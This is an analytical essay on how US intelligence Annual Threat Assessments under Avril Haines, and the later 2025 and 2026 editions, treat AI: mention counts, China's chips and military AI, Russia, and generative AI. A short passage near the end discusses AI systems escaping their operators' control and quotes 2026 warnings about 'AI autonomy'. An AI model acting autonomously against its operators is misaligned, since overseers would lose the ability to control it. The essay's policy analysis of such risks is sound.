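# Artificial intelligence in the US Annual Threat Assessments under Avril Haines, 2021–2024

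## How the Annual Threat Assessment is written, and what Haines's part in it was

The Annual Threat Assessment is an unclassified report on threats to US national security that the Director of National Intelligence (DNI) sends to Congress each year. The DNI heads the US intelligence agencies, known collectively as the intelligence community, and issues the assessment on their behalf. Avril Haines, a lawyer and former deputy director of the CIA, held the post under President Joe Biden from January 2021 to January 2025 and issued an assessment each year from 2021 to 2024. Artificial intelligence (AI) appears a few times in each of the first three and much more often in the fourth. How much that increase means depends on who writes the assessment and when they stop writing.

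### From custom to law

The Senate intelligence committee has held open hearings on worldwide threats since the mid-1990s, for most of that time by custom, but the custom broke down in 2020. In January 2019 Dan Coats, DNI from 2017 to 2019, had presented an assessment that annoyed President Donald Trump. The agencies had judged that Kim Jong Un was unlikely to disarm and that Tehran was complying with the 2015 nuclear deal, both of which conflicted with Trump's policies. A year later, according to CNN's *Intelligence officials ask Congress not to hold threats hearings after angering Trump* (2020), staff from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which publishes the assessment, quietly asked the committees not to hold public hearings. Joseph Maguire, then acting DNI, had been due to present the assessment in mid-February, Time reported. Richard Grenell, the next acting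 DNI, also resisted public testimony, and about six months later a commentator complained in The National Interest's *What Congress Must Know about the Trump Administration's Foreign Policy Failures* that the matter was still unresolved.

No public assessment appeared in 2020, which left a gap of more than two years between Coats's last edition and Haines's first. Any comparison across that gap skips a year of developments in AI.

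Congress responded with Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which became law on 27 December 2020. The U.S. Code lists it as "Annual reports on worldwide threats". The DNI, "in coordination with the heads of the elements of the intelligence community", must submit the report to the House and Senate intelligence and armed services committees by the first Monday in February each year. The report must be unclassified, though the DNI may add a classified annex only to protect sources and methods. If the committees ask, the DNI must testify about the report in open session, and a closed session can follow immediately for anything the witnesses could not discuss in public.

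Haines missed the first deadline, which fell less than two weeks after she took office; the 2021 assessment is dated 9 April. The 2024 edition is dated 5 February, the first Monday of that month, although the public did not see it until March. The practice has continued since Haines left office, and Tulsi Gabbard, a later DNI, presented the 2026 assessment to both intelligence committees that March.

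### Whose view it is

The assessment is drafted through the National Intelligence Council, whose senior analysts are called National Intelligence Officers. ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) describes these officers in its foreword as working "closely and regularly with analysts across the IC [intelligence community]".

Emily Harding, who has been an author, reviewer and recipient of the assessment, described how it is produced in *The Intelligence Community's Annual Threat Assessment*, which the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, published just after the 2021 hearings. By her account, the document runs to some 25 pages and takes months to produce. Eighteen agencies review the judgements, somebody verifies that each line is unclassified, and editors revise the prose repeatedly. Because the final wording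 is the work of a committee, it is likely to be cautious and unlikely to record one official's hunch about where AI is heading.

The introduction to the 2021 assessment, from ODNI (2021), presents the report as "the collective insights of the Intelligence Community", and the release notices from ODNI (2022), ODNI (2023) and ODNI (2024) repeat the phrase. Coats's editions used it too. In *2019 Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community*, Coats (2019) wrote "My statement reflects the collective insights" of the community's men and women, because the document was formally the DNI's own statement for a hearing. Under Haines, the text dropped the first person singular and became a report required by law.

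It would be a mistake, then, to quote a line about Chinese AI from the 2024 assessment as Haines's own opinion. She issued the assessment and answered for it before Congress, but the finished text doesn't show how much she changed in draft.

Some evidence suggests that the analysts did not simply write what the administration wanted. In the 2021 assessment, released the same week Biden announced the withdrawal from Afghanistan, they warned that the Afghan government would struggle to hold off the Taliban if the coalition withdrew its support. Harding took this as a sign of analytical independence, since they must have known which way the policy discussion was going.

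The DNI customarily opens the hearing on the assessment on behalf of all the agency heads present. Haines did so on 14 April 2021, alongside the directors of the CIA, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to the transcript in the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2021), she said she would highlight only a few points and referred senators to the assessment "we issued yesterday" for the detail. KPBS's *Intelligence Chiefs Say China, Russia Are Biggest Threats To U.S* (2021) noted at the time that much of what she said closely followed the written text.

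But choosing what to highlight required judgement, and some of the phrasing was Haines's own. Harding picked out her description of China as an "unparalleled competitor" and her remark about "broadening our definition of national security", which Harding read as a plea to make pandemics and climate change more central to intelligence work. Haines's opening statements and answers to questions are therefore more her own than the assessment is, though she was still speaking for the agencies.

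The hearing records also contain many remarks about AI that came from neither Haines nor the agencies. At the 2021 hearing the committee's chairman, Senator Mark Warner, said he feared that the Chinese Communist Party would try to dominate AI as it had tried to dominate 5G telephone networks. The vice chairman, Senator Marco Rubio, complained that adversaries could use AI and deepfakes (fabricated audio, images or video made with AI to pass as real) without the legal and moral limits that bind the United States. Such personal views are easy to mistake for the agencies' findings, because the committee printed the whole assessment in the same volume as the hearing and the report also serves as written testimony. In 2024 ODNI addressed one copy to the leaders of the House intelligence committee, and the copy it prepared for the Senate opens with the names of Warner and Rubio.

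### How to read it

An assessment takes in information only up to a cut-off date, and the public sees it some time later. For Haines's four editions the dates were these:

| Assessment | Cut-off date | Public release | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 April 2021 | 13 April 2021 | 4 |
| 2022 | 21 January 2022 | 8 March 2022 | 46 |
| 2023 | 18 January 2023 | 8 March 2023 | 49 |
| 2024 | 22 January 2024 | 11 March 2024 | 49 |

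From 2022 on, each assessment was published about seven weeks after its information cut-off. That delay matters little for most subjects in the assessment, but it matters more for AI, which changes quickly. The real lag is also longer than the table suggests, because analysts do most of the drafting well before the cut-off. Even the 2021 edition, with a gap of only four days, missed the power outage at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and the decision to leave Afghanistan. When an assessment omits a recent development, the most likely explanation is often that the text was written too early to include it.

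The assessments also focus on the near term. In 2021 the agencies set out to cover the most direct and serious threats "during the next year", and in 2024 they loosened this to "primarily during the next year". The analysts sometimes look further ahead, but the assessments are a poor place to look for views on where AI might stand in 2035. A thin treatment of AI's long-term dangers reflects the assignment at least as much as the agencies' beliefs.

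The agencies say that the order of topics does not necessarily indicate their importance, but Harding, who knows the drafting from inside, wrote that China comes first "for a reason".

Every edition has a section on new technology, whose title changed from year to year, from "Emerging Technology" in 2021 to "Disruptive Technology" by 2024, but AI also appears in other sections. The agencies explained in the 2021 foreword that they deal with technology "primarily in the sections on threat actors, such as China and Russia", so a reader who checks only the technology section will miss part of the material. They also deliberately left adversaries' vulnerabilities out of the 2021 edition, so the absence of weaknesses in China's AI industry from that edition doesn't mean the analysts saw none.

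Hedges carry more meaning in the assessment than in ordinary prose. Intelligence Community Directive 203, the agencies' standard for analytic writing, puts "probably" at 55 to 80 percent and "almost certainly" at 95 to 99 percent. In the 2024 foreword, the agencies say without a hedge that AI and biotechnology "are rapidly advancing", and that convergence between scientific fields "probably will" bring further breakthroughs. They are more confident about China's economy, where they write that growth "almost certainly will continue slowing". Quoting the assessment without its "probably" presents a judgement that might well be wrong as a fact.

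The evidence behind the judgements stays classified, and in Harding's words the intelligence community "will never 'show its work'" in public. Readers therefore cannot tell from the text whether a sentence on AI rests on many intercepts or a few press reports.

### AI in the assessments before Haines

The series covered AI before 2021. The contents list in *Senate Statement by Daniel Coats, Director of National Intelligence* (Erickson, 2017) shows that Coats's May 2017 assessment had a section called "Emerging and Disruptive Technologies". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, quoted the assessment's statement that advances in AI that benefit the economy "also enable new military capabilities for our adversaries". The dangers Coats listed included cyber attacks, accidents and unemployment.

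The next year's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (Coats, 2018) defined AI as a field of computer science whose systems are designed to imitate aspects of human cognition. It described AI's spread as "likely to prompt new national security concerns", but its examples were modest. Machine learning, in which systems learn patterns from data, could automate laborious work such as analysing satellite images or defending networks, and more capable AI tools could affect jobs and privacy.

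ODNI's *Worldwide Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2019) gave AI its own subsection, "Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy". The agencies described a global race to develop AI and expected people to trust AI systems with more and more decisions. They also warned that several advanced systems might interact in unexpected ways, raising the risk of "economic miscalculation or battlefield surprise".

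The assessments under Coats, which are the baseline for Haines's editions, already listed AI among disruptive technologies, defined it and described some specific fears about it. But neither the 2018 passage nor the 2019 subsection ties AI to a named country. They refer to "adversaries" or a global race, and treat AI as a general condition of the coming years.

### Counting the mentions

In this comparison of the editions, each "AI" or "artificial intelligence" in the body text counts as one mention, and so does the combined form "artificial intelligence (AI)". Headings and contents lists are excluded, and "machine learning" is counted separately. By this rule, the 2019 assessment has five mentions of AI, all in the one subsection, and one of machine learning.

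The counting rule misses some passages about AI. The single mention of machine learning is in a warning that adversaries "probably will attempt to use deep fakes or similar machine-learning technologies" in influence campaigns against the United States. That passage is plainly about AI but doesn't add to the AI count. Neither does a passage on China's use of facial recognition to monitor its population. Differences in length also distort the counts. The contents list for 2021 ends at page 27 and the one for 2024 at page 40, so the later edition had more room for every subject.

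The 2019 warning also predates the terms used in the 2024 edition. Generative AI means AI systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request; ChatGPT is the best-known example. People can use these systems to make deepfakes, but the two terms are not interchangeable, since most of what generative AI produces deceives nobody. Malign influence is a broader term, which the agencies use for covert or deceptive foreign efforts to sway opinion, policy or elections. Much of this activity needs no AI.

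## AI in the assessments of 2021, 2022 and 2023

Haines's first three assessments together mention AI only seven times in nearly a hundred pages. Coats's 2019 assessment alone mentions it five times and, unlike any of these three, has a subsection on it. Coverage of AI therefore dipped before it jumped in 2024.

| Assessment | Technology section | Mentions of AI | Mentions of machine learning | Countries tied to AI |
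|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Emerging Technology" (page 20) | 3 | 0 | China, Russia |
| 2022 | "Innovative Use of New Technology" (pages 22–23) | 2 | 0 | None |
| 2023 | "Developments in Technology" (pages 26–27) | 2 | 1 | China |

These counts cover all of each document. The closing chapters, on conflict and instability around the world, do not mention AI in any of the three years.

The length of the assessments explains little of the variation in how often they mention AI. The 2023 assessment has 39 pages of text, compared with 27 in 2021, but mentions AI less often. It is also nearly as long as the 2024 assessment, so length cannot account for much of the increase in mentions in 2024.

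### 2021: three mentions on one page

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2021) mentions AI three times, all on page 20. The intelligence agencies wrote there that US leadership in new technology was "increasingly challenged, primarily by China", and they expected new developments to come from more countries "with less warning". New technologies also spread quickly to small groups and individuals, which can be beneficial or destabilising. For that reason the agencies wanted "extra attention" for several fields, listing AI alongside computing, biotechnology and manufacturing. This amounts to a request for early warning, and the agencies did not describe anything AI had done or might do.

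AI comes up again in the paragraph on China, a country that aims to lead in various emerging technologies by 2030. The agencies thought China stood out for its well-funded strategy of acquiring technology as well as inventing it. They pointed to Military-Civil Fusion, a policy of joining civilian and military development, and to a National Intelligence Law that requires Chinese organisations to share technology and information with the military and the security services. If that account is right, the difference between a commercial AI company and a military supplier means less in China than in the United States. The agencies named AI, biotechnology and advanced computing as "broad enabling technologies" that Beijing considers critical to its military and economic future. They contrasted these with narrower needs such as secure communications.

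The remaining mention is about Russia. Moscow also treated advanced science as a matter of national security, but "resource constraints" had forced it to concentrate its own research on a few technologies, "such as military applications of AI". This is the most specific of the three mentions, and it suggests that military AI mattered enough to Moscow to remain a research priority despite a shortage of money. The agencies had said in the foreword that they were leaving out adversaries' vulnerabilities, so mentioning this shortage was something of an exception. They gave no example of a Russian system and did not judge how good Russia's military AI was.

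Neither the China chapter nor the Russia chapter mentions AI, although the agencies promised in the foreword to cover technology mainly in the chapters on adversaries. In the China chapter, they wrote that China "leads the world in applying surveillance systems and censorship", particularly against minorities such as the Uyghurs, and that it was using its pandemic aid to export surveillance tools. They did not say what part AI played in this, although they had mentioned facial recognition in 2019.

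The 2019 warning about deepfakes was also missing from the 2021, 2022 and 2023 assessments. One plausible reason is that the foreign operations the agencies had just watched used simpler methods. Iran, for instance, tried to influence the 2020 presidential election by sending threatening messages to voters, and the agencies expected it to continue with disinformation and recycled anti-American content, none of which requires AI.

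### What Haines added at the 2021 hearing

Haines named AI once when she presented the assessment to the Senate, according to the transcript, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Open Hearing* (2021). She began her remarks on technology with two sentences taken almost word for word from the foreword, then departed from it to say that the country needed to focus on "the competition in critical technical areas". She listed seven: high-performance computing, microelectronics, biotechnology, AI, quantum computing, fibre optics and metamaterials (engineered materials with properties not found in nature).

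Four of those seven (microelectronics, quantum computing, fibre optics and metamaterials) do not appear in the written assessment. Haines introduced the list with the words "as you have all stressed to us", crediting the senators with the concern, so the list is weak evidence that she privately ranked AI higher than the agencies did. AI was one of seven items, and she was discussing competition between countries, not danger from the technology itself.

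Haines did not mention AI by name when senators questioned her, though they gave her opportunities to. Mark Warner, the chairman, said the committee was looking into AI and quantum computing, and asked how the agencies could build the expertise to follow China's rise in such fields. Haines replied that China was "increasingly catching up to us" in a series of technology sectors. To tell policymakers how fast China was moving and what this meant for national security and supply chains, she said, the agencies had to be "as smart about technology" as anyone else in government or society. She mainly wanted to recruit and keep experts, and to have staff move in and out of private companies, which she thought would achieve more than meetings.

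Senator Roy Blunt observed that using AI depends partly on how much information there is to train it on, then asked about Chinese plans for 138 commercial satellites able to photograph the globe every ten minutes. He did not spell out the connection, but a constant supply of images would be useful training data for a system that learns to recognise ships or missile launchers. Haines answered only the part about space, saying that China was working hard to contest American leadership there. She asked to leave the details for that afternoon's closed session, so anything she said there about AI is not public.

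Haines's most interesting departure from the text concerned Military-Civil Fusion, which the agencies had presented as a source of Chinese strength. When Senator Bob Casey asked whether it put American supply chains at risk, she agreed that Beijing could direct private companies in ways Washington does not, and called this a short-term advantage. She doubted that it would last, because she thought the flexibility of the American system sustained its private market over time. She was speaking about technology in general, but the point applies to AI, where private companies do much of the leading work. The agencies had kept this sort of judgement about an adversary's weaknesses out of the written text.

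General Paul Nakasone, then director of the National Security Agency, was more direct. While discussing America's "competitive advantages", he called AI, big data, machine learning and space critical capabilities with far-reaching implications for the economy and national security.

### 2022: military AI as a great-power technology

In the 2022 assessment, ODNI mentioned AI twice and did not tie it to any country. The technology section omits China and Russia, which were prominent in that section the year before. The only foreign countries it names are Azerbaijan and Ethiopia, both as users of drones.

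In 2021 the agencies had mostly asked who was ahead in developing technology. Under the new title, "Innovative Use of New Technology," they turned to who could make use of it. They wrote that the threat from a new technology "will ultimately hinge" on how it is used by particular actors, each with its own goals, strengths and vulnerabilities.

AI first appears in a description of how technology spreads. The agencies wrote that unrelated fields were converging, countries were competing to lock in an advantage, and new technologies were maturing faster. They also saw the line between commercial and military work blurring, particularly in fields with broad effects on society, such as AI, biotechnology, robotics and automation, and smart materials and manufacturing. Emerging technologies were improving many areas of life, they added, but were also forcing people and governments to adjust, and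 some would struggle and might face growing inequality.

The second mention, on the next page, contains the year's only real judgement about AI. The agencies wrote that some technologies "probably will remain within the purview of great powers and wealthier states", and gave hypersonic systems and "nascent efforts to operationalize military AI" as examples. The latter phrase means that work to turn military AI from a research project into something forces can rely on in the field had barely begun.

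The assessments contrast these technologies with cheaper ones that were already spreading. Smaller states and armed groups could use relatively inexpensive cyber tools and unmanned aircraft and boats "to achieve high impact and even strategic-level effects", as Azerbaijan and Ethiopia had recently shown on the battlefield. Many air and naval defences were designed for attacks by a fairly small number of expensive crewed aircraft, ships or ground-based missiles, and may cope badly with large numbers of cheap drones.

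The agencies did not explain why they grouped military AI with hypersonic weapons rather than drones, but the likely reasons are cost and difficulty. An army that wants AI to find targets or plan operations needs suitable data, computing power, engineers, and compatible sensors and communications. It also has to test the system well enough for commanders to trust it. In early 2022 few countries could do all of that.

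The judgement is easier to defend for large, integrated military systems than for individual tools, because AI is software and an army can install software on a cheap drone. Once a program that recognises vehicles has been developed and trained, copying it costs almost nothing, unlike copying a hypersonic missile. The agencies' own remark about blurred lines between commercial and military work also weakens the judgement, because a poorer state or an armed group might adapt a commercial product without paying for the research.

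It also seems to conflict with the 2021 text, which listed AI among technologies that needed watching because new capabilities were reaching small groups and individuals. The two positions are compatible if AI in general spreads while serious military uses stay with rich countries, but the agencies did not say whether they had changed their minds or were discussing different things.

### 2023: faster than the rules

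The 2023 assessment gave AI more prominence. In the first sentence of the technology section, ODNI warned that new technologies, "particularly in the fields of AI and biotechnology", were being developed and were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". Both earlier editions had first mentioned AI in a list of four fields.

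The concern also changed. In 2021 the agencies worried that the United States could fall behind China in AI. The 2023 sentence describes a problem that would remain even if the United States stayed ahead, since American companies and regulators could also fail to keep up with the technology. This is the closest any of the three editions comes to treating AI as hazardous in itself. However, the agencies did not specify the dangerous outcomes, and the sentence also covers biotechnology, so reading it as a warning about AI escaping human control would be a stretch. They reworded the sentence a year later, and the version that CDO Magazine (2024) quoted no longer mentions dangerous outcomes.

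The agencies also said that emerging technologies would probably combine into breakthroughs that specialists in any one field would not foresee. In the edition's only mention of machine learning, they gave the example of its convergence with high-performance computing and big data, which could have "broad yet unidentified consequences" for defence, the economy and political stability. The words "yet unidentified" are unusually candid for a threat assessment, since the analysts expected important consequences but could not say what they would be.

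The agencies were more concrete about data. They wrote that adversaries increasingly saw it as a strategic resource and were collecting data, including Americans' personal details and commercial and government records, to make their spying, influence campaigns and attacks more effective. They also wrote that analysing massive amounts of data could help "shape political discourse through disinformation operations". Neither passage uses the term AI, though AI is an obvious tool for both tasks.

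The other mention of AI comes fifteen pages earlier, in the last point of the China chapter, where the agencies wrote that China was rapidly improving its AI and big data analytics, "which could expand beyond domestic use". They did not explain the domestic use, but elsewhere in the chapter they again described China as the world leader in surveillance and censorship, so they probably meant China's monitoring of its own population.

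"Beyond domestic use" might mean that Beijing would sell such systems to other governments, or that it would use them itself against people abroad. The sentence's position favours the second reading, because it comes under "Malign Influence Operations", directly after a passage on how Beijing monitors Chinese students overseas for dissident views, pressures relatives in China and tries to influence American academics. Software that can sort large numbers of messages and personal records would make that work easier. Exports remain possible, since the agencies call China's technology industry "a key global supplier" of surveillance technology in another chapter. The word "could" also commits the agencies to much less than "probably will" would.

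The China chapter also has a long passage on technology and economics that covers semiconductors, minerals, batteries, medicines and solar panels, but not AI. The omission is odd because the United States had restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, partly to slow Chinese work on AI. The agencies noted that Western export controls were causing China difficulties and pushing it towards older, simpler chips. They also reported that in June 2022 China had 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the United States had 128. These facts bear on how far China could get with AI, but the agencies did not make that connection. The 2023 assessment also omits Russia's military AI, which the 2021 assessment had singled out.

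### Why generative AI is missing from the 2023 assessment

None of the three editions mentions generative AI, ChatGPT or deepfakes. The omission is not very surprising in 2021 and 2022, but it is harder to explain in 2023, because ChatGPT was famous by the time that edition was made public.

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The cut-off for the 2023 assessment, published on 8 March, was 18 January. That gave analysts only seven weeks to study the new product, agree on what it meant for national security and get the wording through review.

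Timing may explain why the agencies did not mention ChatGPT, but nobody has shown that it does, and there is some evidence against it. The cut-off did not prevent them from mentioning it, and the Iran chapter discusses other recent events, the protests "in late 2022 and early 2023". However, widespread unrest in Iran was clearly relevant to their work, while a chatbot that wrote essays and computer code may not have looked like a threat to national security in January 2023.

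Image generators such as Stable Diffusion reached the public in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT, and the intelligence agencies had warned about deepfakes in 2019. In the 2023 assessment, the agencies predicted that foreign states' malicious use of digital technology would become "more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex" over the next few years and would threaten to distort public information. They did not name generative AI, though their prediction describes much of what people soon came to fear from it.

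## China, Russia and military AI in the 2024 assessment

ODNI mentioned AI 21 times in the 2024 assessment, compared with seven times in the previous three editions combined. Five of the 21 mentions were of generative AI. The count excludes "machine learning", which appears twice.

| Part of the 2024 assessment | Pages with mentions | Mentions of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Foreword | 6 | 2 |
| China | 9, 10 and 12 | 7 |
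| Russia | 17 | 1 |
| Iran and North Korea | None | 0 |
| "Disruptive Technology" | 30–31 | 10 |
| "Digital Authoritarianism and Transnational Repression" | 31 | 1 |

The count of AI mentions slightly overstates the change, because one bullet point on Chinese diplomacy mentions AI twice, once in the name "AI Governance Initiative" and once in describing it. But AI also appears in more places than before, including the foreword for the first time in the four years. The 2024 assessment mentions AI seven times by page 10, as often as the previous three editions combined, and its technology section starts twenty pages later.

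In the foreword, the agencies wrote that the competition between democratic and authoritarian governments "exploits technological advancements", among them AI, biotechnology and microelectronics, to gain influence over "worldwide narratives". That description suits microelectronics poorly, and it fits little of what follows on China, which is mostly about money, chips and weapons.

### China's money and chips

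The agencies wrote that China wants to become a science and technology superpower and use that position for economic, political and military gain. They listed five Chinese priorities: AI, energy, biotechnology, quantum information science and semiconductors. They said China's methods include investment, recruitment and academic collaboration, as well as theft, hacking and illicit purchases.

The 2024 assessment gives one funding figure: in 2023 an unnamed Chinese state-owned enterprise signalled that it planned to invest at least $13.7 billion in new industries, including AI, advanced chips, biotechnology and new materials. This figure does not measure China's spending on AI, because the money was planned rather than spent and the assessment gives neither AI's share nor a timetable.

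China also announced its Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 to win international support for "its vision of AI governance". The agencies did not describe that vision, but two pages earlier they had written that the Chinese Communist Party would foster "global norms that favor its authoritarian system". They probably saw the initiative as part of that effort.

US intelligence agencies reported in the 2024 assessment that China was making progress in producing 7-nanometre chips for mobile devices and cryptocurrency mining with equipment it already had. Chipmakers label generations of manufacturing technology in nanometres, with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. The agencies expected China to struggle to make high-quality, cutting-edge chips in large volumes without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuit patterns. China was much stronger in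 older chips. Based on factories due to open, the agencies projected that it would make 40 percent of the world's 28-nanometre chips by 2025.

Companies train large AI models on many advanced chips, so a shortage would limit what Chinese developers could do. The agencies did not make this connection in 2023 or 2024. ODNI did not state it until 2026, when it wrote that advanced chips "underpin the most advanced AI R&D".

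### AI in China's armed forces and intelligence services

The 2024 assessment was the first under Haines to list specific Chinese military uses of AI. The agencies wrote that the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, was researching AI for missile guidance, for detecting and identifying targets, and for autonomous systems.

The agencies wrote that the PLA was "researching" AI for the three uses on the list, but did not claim that it had deployed AI for any of them. In the preceding sentence of the assessment, they wrote that the PLA was "developing and deploying" technology to process information "at scale and machine speed". They named no system and did not say whether AI would affect the outcome of a war over Taiwan. They were more definite about China's lack of recent combat experience, which they thought would probably make the PLA less effective.

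The 2024 assessment also mentions AI in a passage on espionage, where the agencies wrote that China's intelligence services would turn more of their monitoring and analysis on political targets abroad, and that China was "rapidly expanding and improving its AI and big data analytics capabilities for intelligence operations". This suggests that when the agencies wrote in 2023 that China's AI "could expand beyond domestic use", they were thinking more of Beijing's own use of AI against people in other countries than of exports.

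### Russia, Iran and North Korea

The 2024 assessment does not mention AI in its passages on Russia's armed forces, cyber operations and space programme, and its Russia chapter has no technology passage. It links Russia to AI only twice, both times in connection with influence operations and deepfakes.

This gap is strange because in 2021 the agencies had named military AI as one of the few technologies Moscow was still concentrating on. By January 2024 Russia had also been fighting in Ukraine for nearly two years, and the agencies discussed its mines, artillery and long-range weapons, but not AI. They may have seen little AI at the front worth reporting, or they may have kept what they saw classified.

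The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment did not mention AI in connection with Iran or North Korea either, although its chapters on both countries covered drones and hacking. North Korea had recently displayed drones resembling the American Reaper and Global Hawk, and the assessment said only that they were probably less capable than the originals.

### "Disruptive Technology"

The technology section opens by revising a 2023 sentence about AI and biotechnology. The 2023 assessment said new technologies were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes", while the 2024 assessment said their rate of spread made it "challenging" to "shape norms regarding civil liberties, privacy, and ethics".

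The new sentence is milder. It describes companies and governments as struggling to keep up rather than falling behind, and it no longer mentions preventing harm. It adds civil liberties and ethics, which suit a concern about surveillance better than one about accidents or weapons. The milder wording does not show that the agencies had become less worried, because further down the page they described specific dangers, which they had not done in 2023.

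The agencies next judged that combining technologies was "likely" to produce breakthroughs, which could lead to the rapid development of asymmetric threats, meaning ways for a weaker opponent to hurt a stronger one. They gave advanced drones as an example. A year earlier they had called the consequences of such combinations "yet unidentified", so naming an example was some progress. The illustration that follows is about stealth materials, not AI.

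The central judgement was that AI was moving "into its industrial age". The agencies did not define the phrase, but they probably meant that AI was passing from research into mass use. They expected "potentially huge economic impacts for both winners and followers" and unintended consequences ranging from deepfakes and misinformation to "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons".

The agencies did not say who might use AI to write computer viruses, or whether anyone already had. Their passage on cybercrime does not mention AI, although the obvious worry is that it would let people with little skill write harmful software. The agencies wrote there that attacks had become easier for newcomers because of cheap, anonymous online infrastructure and growing specialisation among criminals. The pages on chemical and biological weapons do not mention AI either, so both warnings appear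 only in half a sentence of the document.

The agencies also saw benefits in generative AI, calling it a means of "discovering and designing novel technologies" that could make a country more competitive. Their main example was medicine. Developing a new drug takes more than ten years and billions of dollars on average. Machine-learning models can predict how a candidate drug might behave in the body, so researchers spend less laboratory time on compounds that will not work. Chinese researchers had called generative AI "revolutionary" for this purpose. Similar predictions could help someone look for poisons, which may explain the warning about chemical weapons, though the agencies did not connect the two.

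The 2024 Annual Threat Assessment said China was pursuing AI for "smart cities, mass surveillance, healthcare, drug discovery, and intelligent weapons platforms". It did not explain what an intelligent weapons platform was or how close China was to having one. It also said Chinese companies already led the world in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance technology, but did not list language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, among China's strengths. Earlier editions under Haines had described China as the leader in surveillance without saying that AI was part of the reason.

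The table separates what the agencies reported as happening from what they thought China wanted and what they expected.

| Subject | Reported as happening | China's aims | Forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI industry | World lead in voice and image recognition, video analytics and surveillance | Technological superpower status; support for its vision of AI governance | None specific to AI |
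| Chips | 7-nanometre chips for mobile devices and cryptocurrency mining | Less dependence on foreign technology | Difficulty making cutting-edge chips in volume; 40 percent of 28-nanometre chips by 2025 |
| Chinese armed forces | Research on AI for missile guidance, targeting and autonomous systems | Fully modernised forces by 2035 | None specific to AI |
| AI in general | Rapid development and spread | Not applicable | Large economic effects; AI-generated viruses or new chemical weapons |

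Most of the material on China describes current activity or ambitions, and the agencies did not predict how good its AI would become. The most alarming forecasts concern AI in general and include no dates or estimates of likelihood.

### AI systems that fail or escape control

None of the 21 mentions concerns an AI system that malfunctions badly or acts against its operators' wishes. The phrase "unintended consequences" comes closest, but most of the examples are unintended only by the developer, because someone has to decide to make a deepfake, a virus or a chemical weapon. Misinformation is a partial exception, since chatbots also produce false statements that nobody asked for.

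Much of this follows from the agencies' job, which is mainly to watch foreign governments and armed groups. They also organise much of the assessment by who poses the threat. In January 2024 the most advanced AI systems came from American companies, and monitoring those companies is mostly outside the role of US intelligence agencies. If one of those systems escaped its operators' control, there would be no hostile government behind it for the agencies to watch.

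But a focus on foreign threats doesn't fully explain the omission. The same document covers droughts, El Niño and pandemics, which can occur without a hostile actor, and discusses whether Covid-19 began with a laboratory accident. In 2019 the agencies warned that advanced AI systems might interact in unexpected ways on the battlefield.

Some AI failures would also be foreign threats, such as a Chinese autonomous weapon mistaking an American ship for a target. The agencies reported Chinese research on target identification and autonomous systems, and they warned separately about miscalculation in the South China Sea, but they did not consider whether AI might cause such an incident. The omission is weak evidence that they thought the risk was small, particularly because the assessment looks mainly at the coming year.

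### The 2025 and 2026 assessments

Tulsi Gabbard issued the next two assessments as DNI. The first, the 2025 edition, mentions AI 15 times, ten times in the China chapter and five in the Russia chapter. It omits the earlier technology section covering all countries, along with that section's warnings about AI-generated viruses and chemical weapons.

The agencies were more specific about China's ambitions than in 2024, when their assessment gave no date for China's AI goals. They now judged that China "almost certainly" had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's "most influential AI power by 2030". They also thought the PLA probably planned to use large language models for deception and to "enable attack networks". They repeated the 2024 sentence on Chinese companies' lead in voice and image recognition almost word for word, but added that China was experiencing a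 boom in generative AI.

The 2024 assessment also covered Russia's military AI again. Moscow was using "nascent AI applications on and off the battlefield", including AI-enabled equipment for stopping drones in Ukraine. The agencies expected this to improve Russia's tactics in any future conflict with the United States or NATO.

The 2026 assessment mentions AI 21 times, as often as the 2024 one. Yet Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) found that it treated AI "far more prominently" than in either of the previous two years, and Small Wars Journal (2026) wrote that AI had risen from a supporting capability to a central driver of power and risk. The 2026 assessment differs in where it discusses AI and how strong its claims are. AI has its own subsection, which opens by calling it "a defining technology for the 21st century".

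Eighteen of the text's 21 mentions of AI are on two pages, and the passages on Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorism contain none. This gives little support to Defense One's description of AI as a force that cuts across the threats from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and terrorist groups. By that measure, AI was more widely spread through the 2024 assessment.

The biggest change since 2024 concerns combat. The agencies had previously written about Chinese research on finding targets, but ODNI now wrote that AI "has already been employed in recent conflicts" to influence targeting and speed up decisions. It called this a significant shift in modern warfare but did not name the conflicts or the armies. It also wrote that drones, especially combined with commercial imagery and AI, would make real-time surveillance and targeting "achievable for many militaries". In 2022 the agencies had expected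 early military AI to remain mostly with great powers and wealthier states. ODNI did not mention that earlier judgement, which had held up poorly.

China was now "the most capable competitor" and still aimed to overtake the United States by 2030. But the agencies also raised a danger that did not depend on China. They wrote that it was essential for humans to "maintain control of the machines", and that military and intelligence uses needed careful engineering to reduce the "risk of AI autonomy" before wide deployment. The Haines assessments and the 2025 one contain no similar warning. The warning offers little as intelligence, since the agencies recommended keeping control without explaining how people might lose it or how likely that was.

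*DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), from the Senate hearing, includes an example of AI in cybercrime that is not in the written assessment. Gabbard said that in August 2025 attackers used an AI tool to extort data from governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions. Defense One reported that China ran the operation, but Gabbard did not attribute it to any country. The use of AI she described was less advanced than the AI-generated viruses that the agencies had imagined in 2024.

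Gabbard also went further than the published report on human control, saying that humans must remain in charge of machines that "may threaten to autonomously violate the interests of the American people". That phrase is not in the report, although she had told the senators at the start that she was presenting the intelligence community's assessment and not her own opinions.

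## Generative AI and foreign influence in the 2024 assessment

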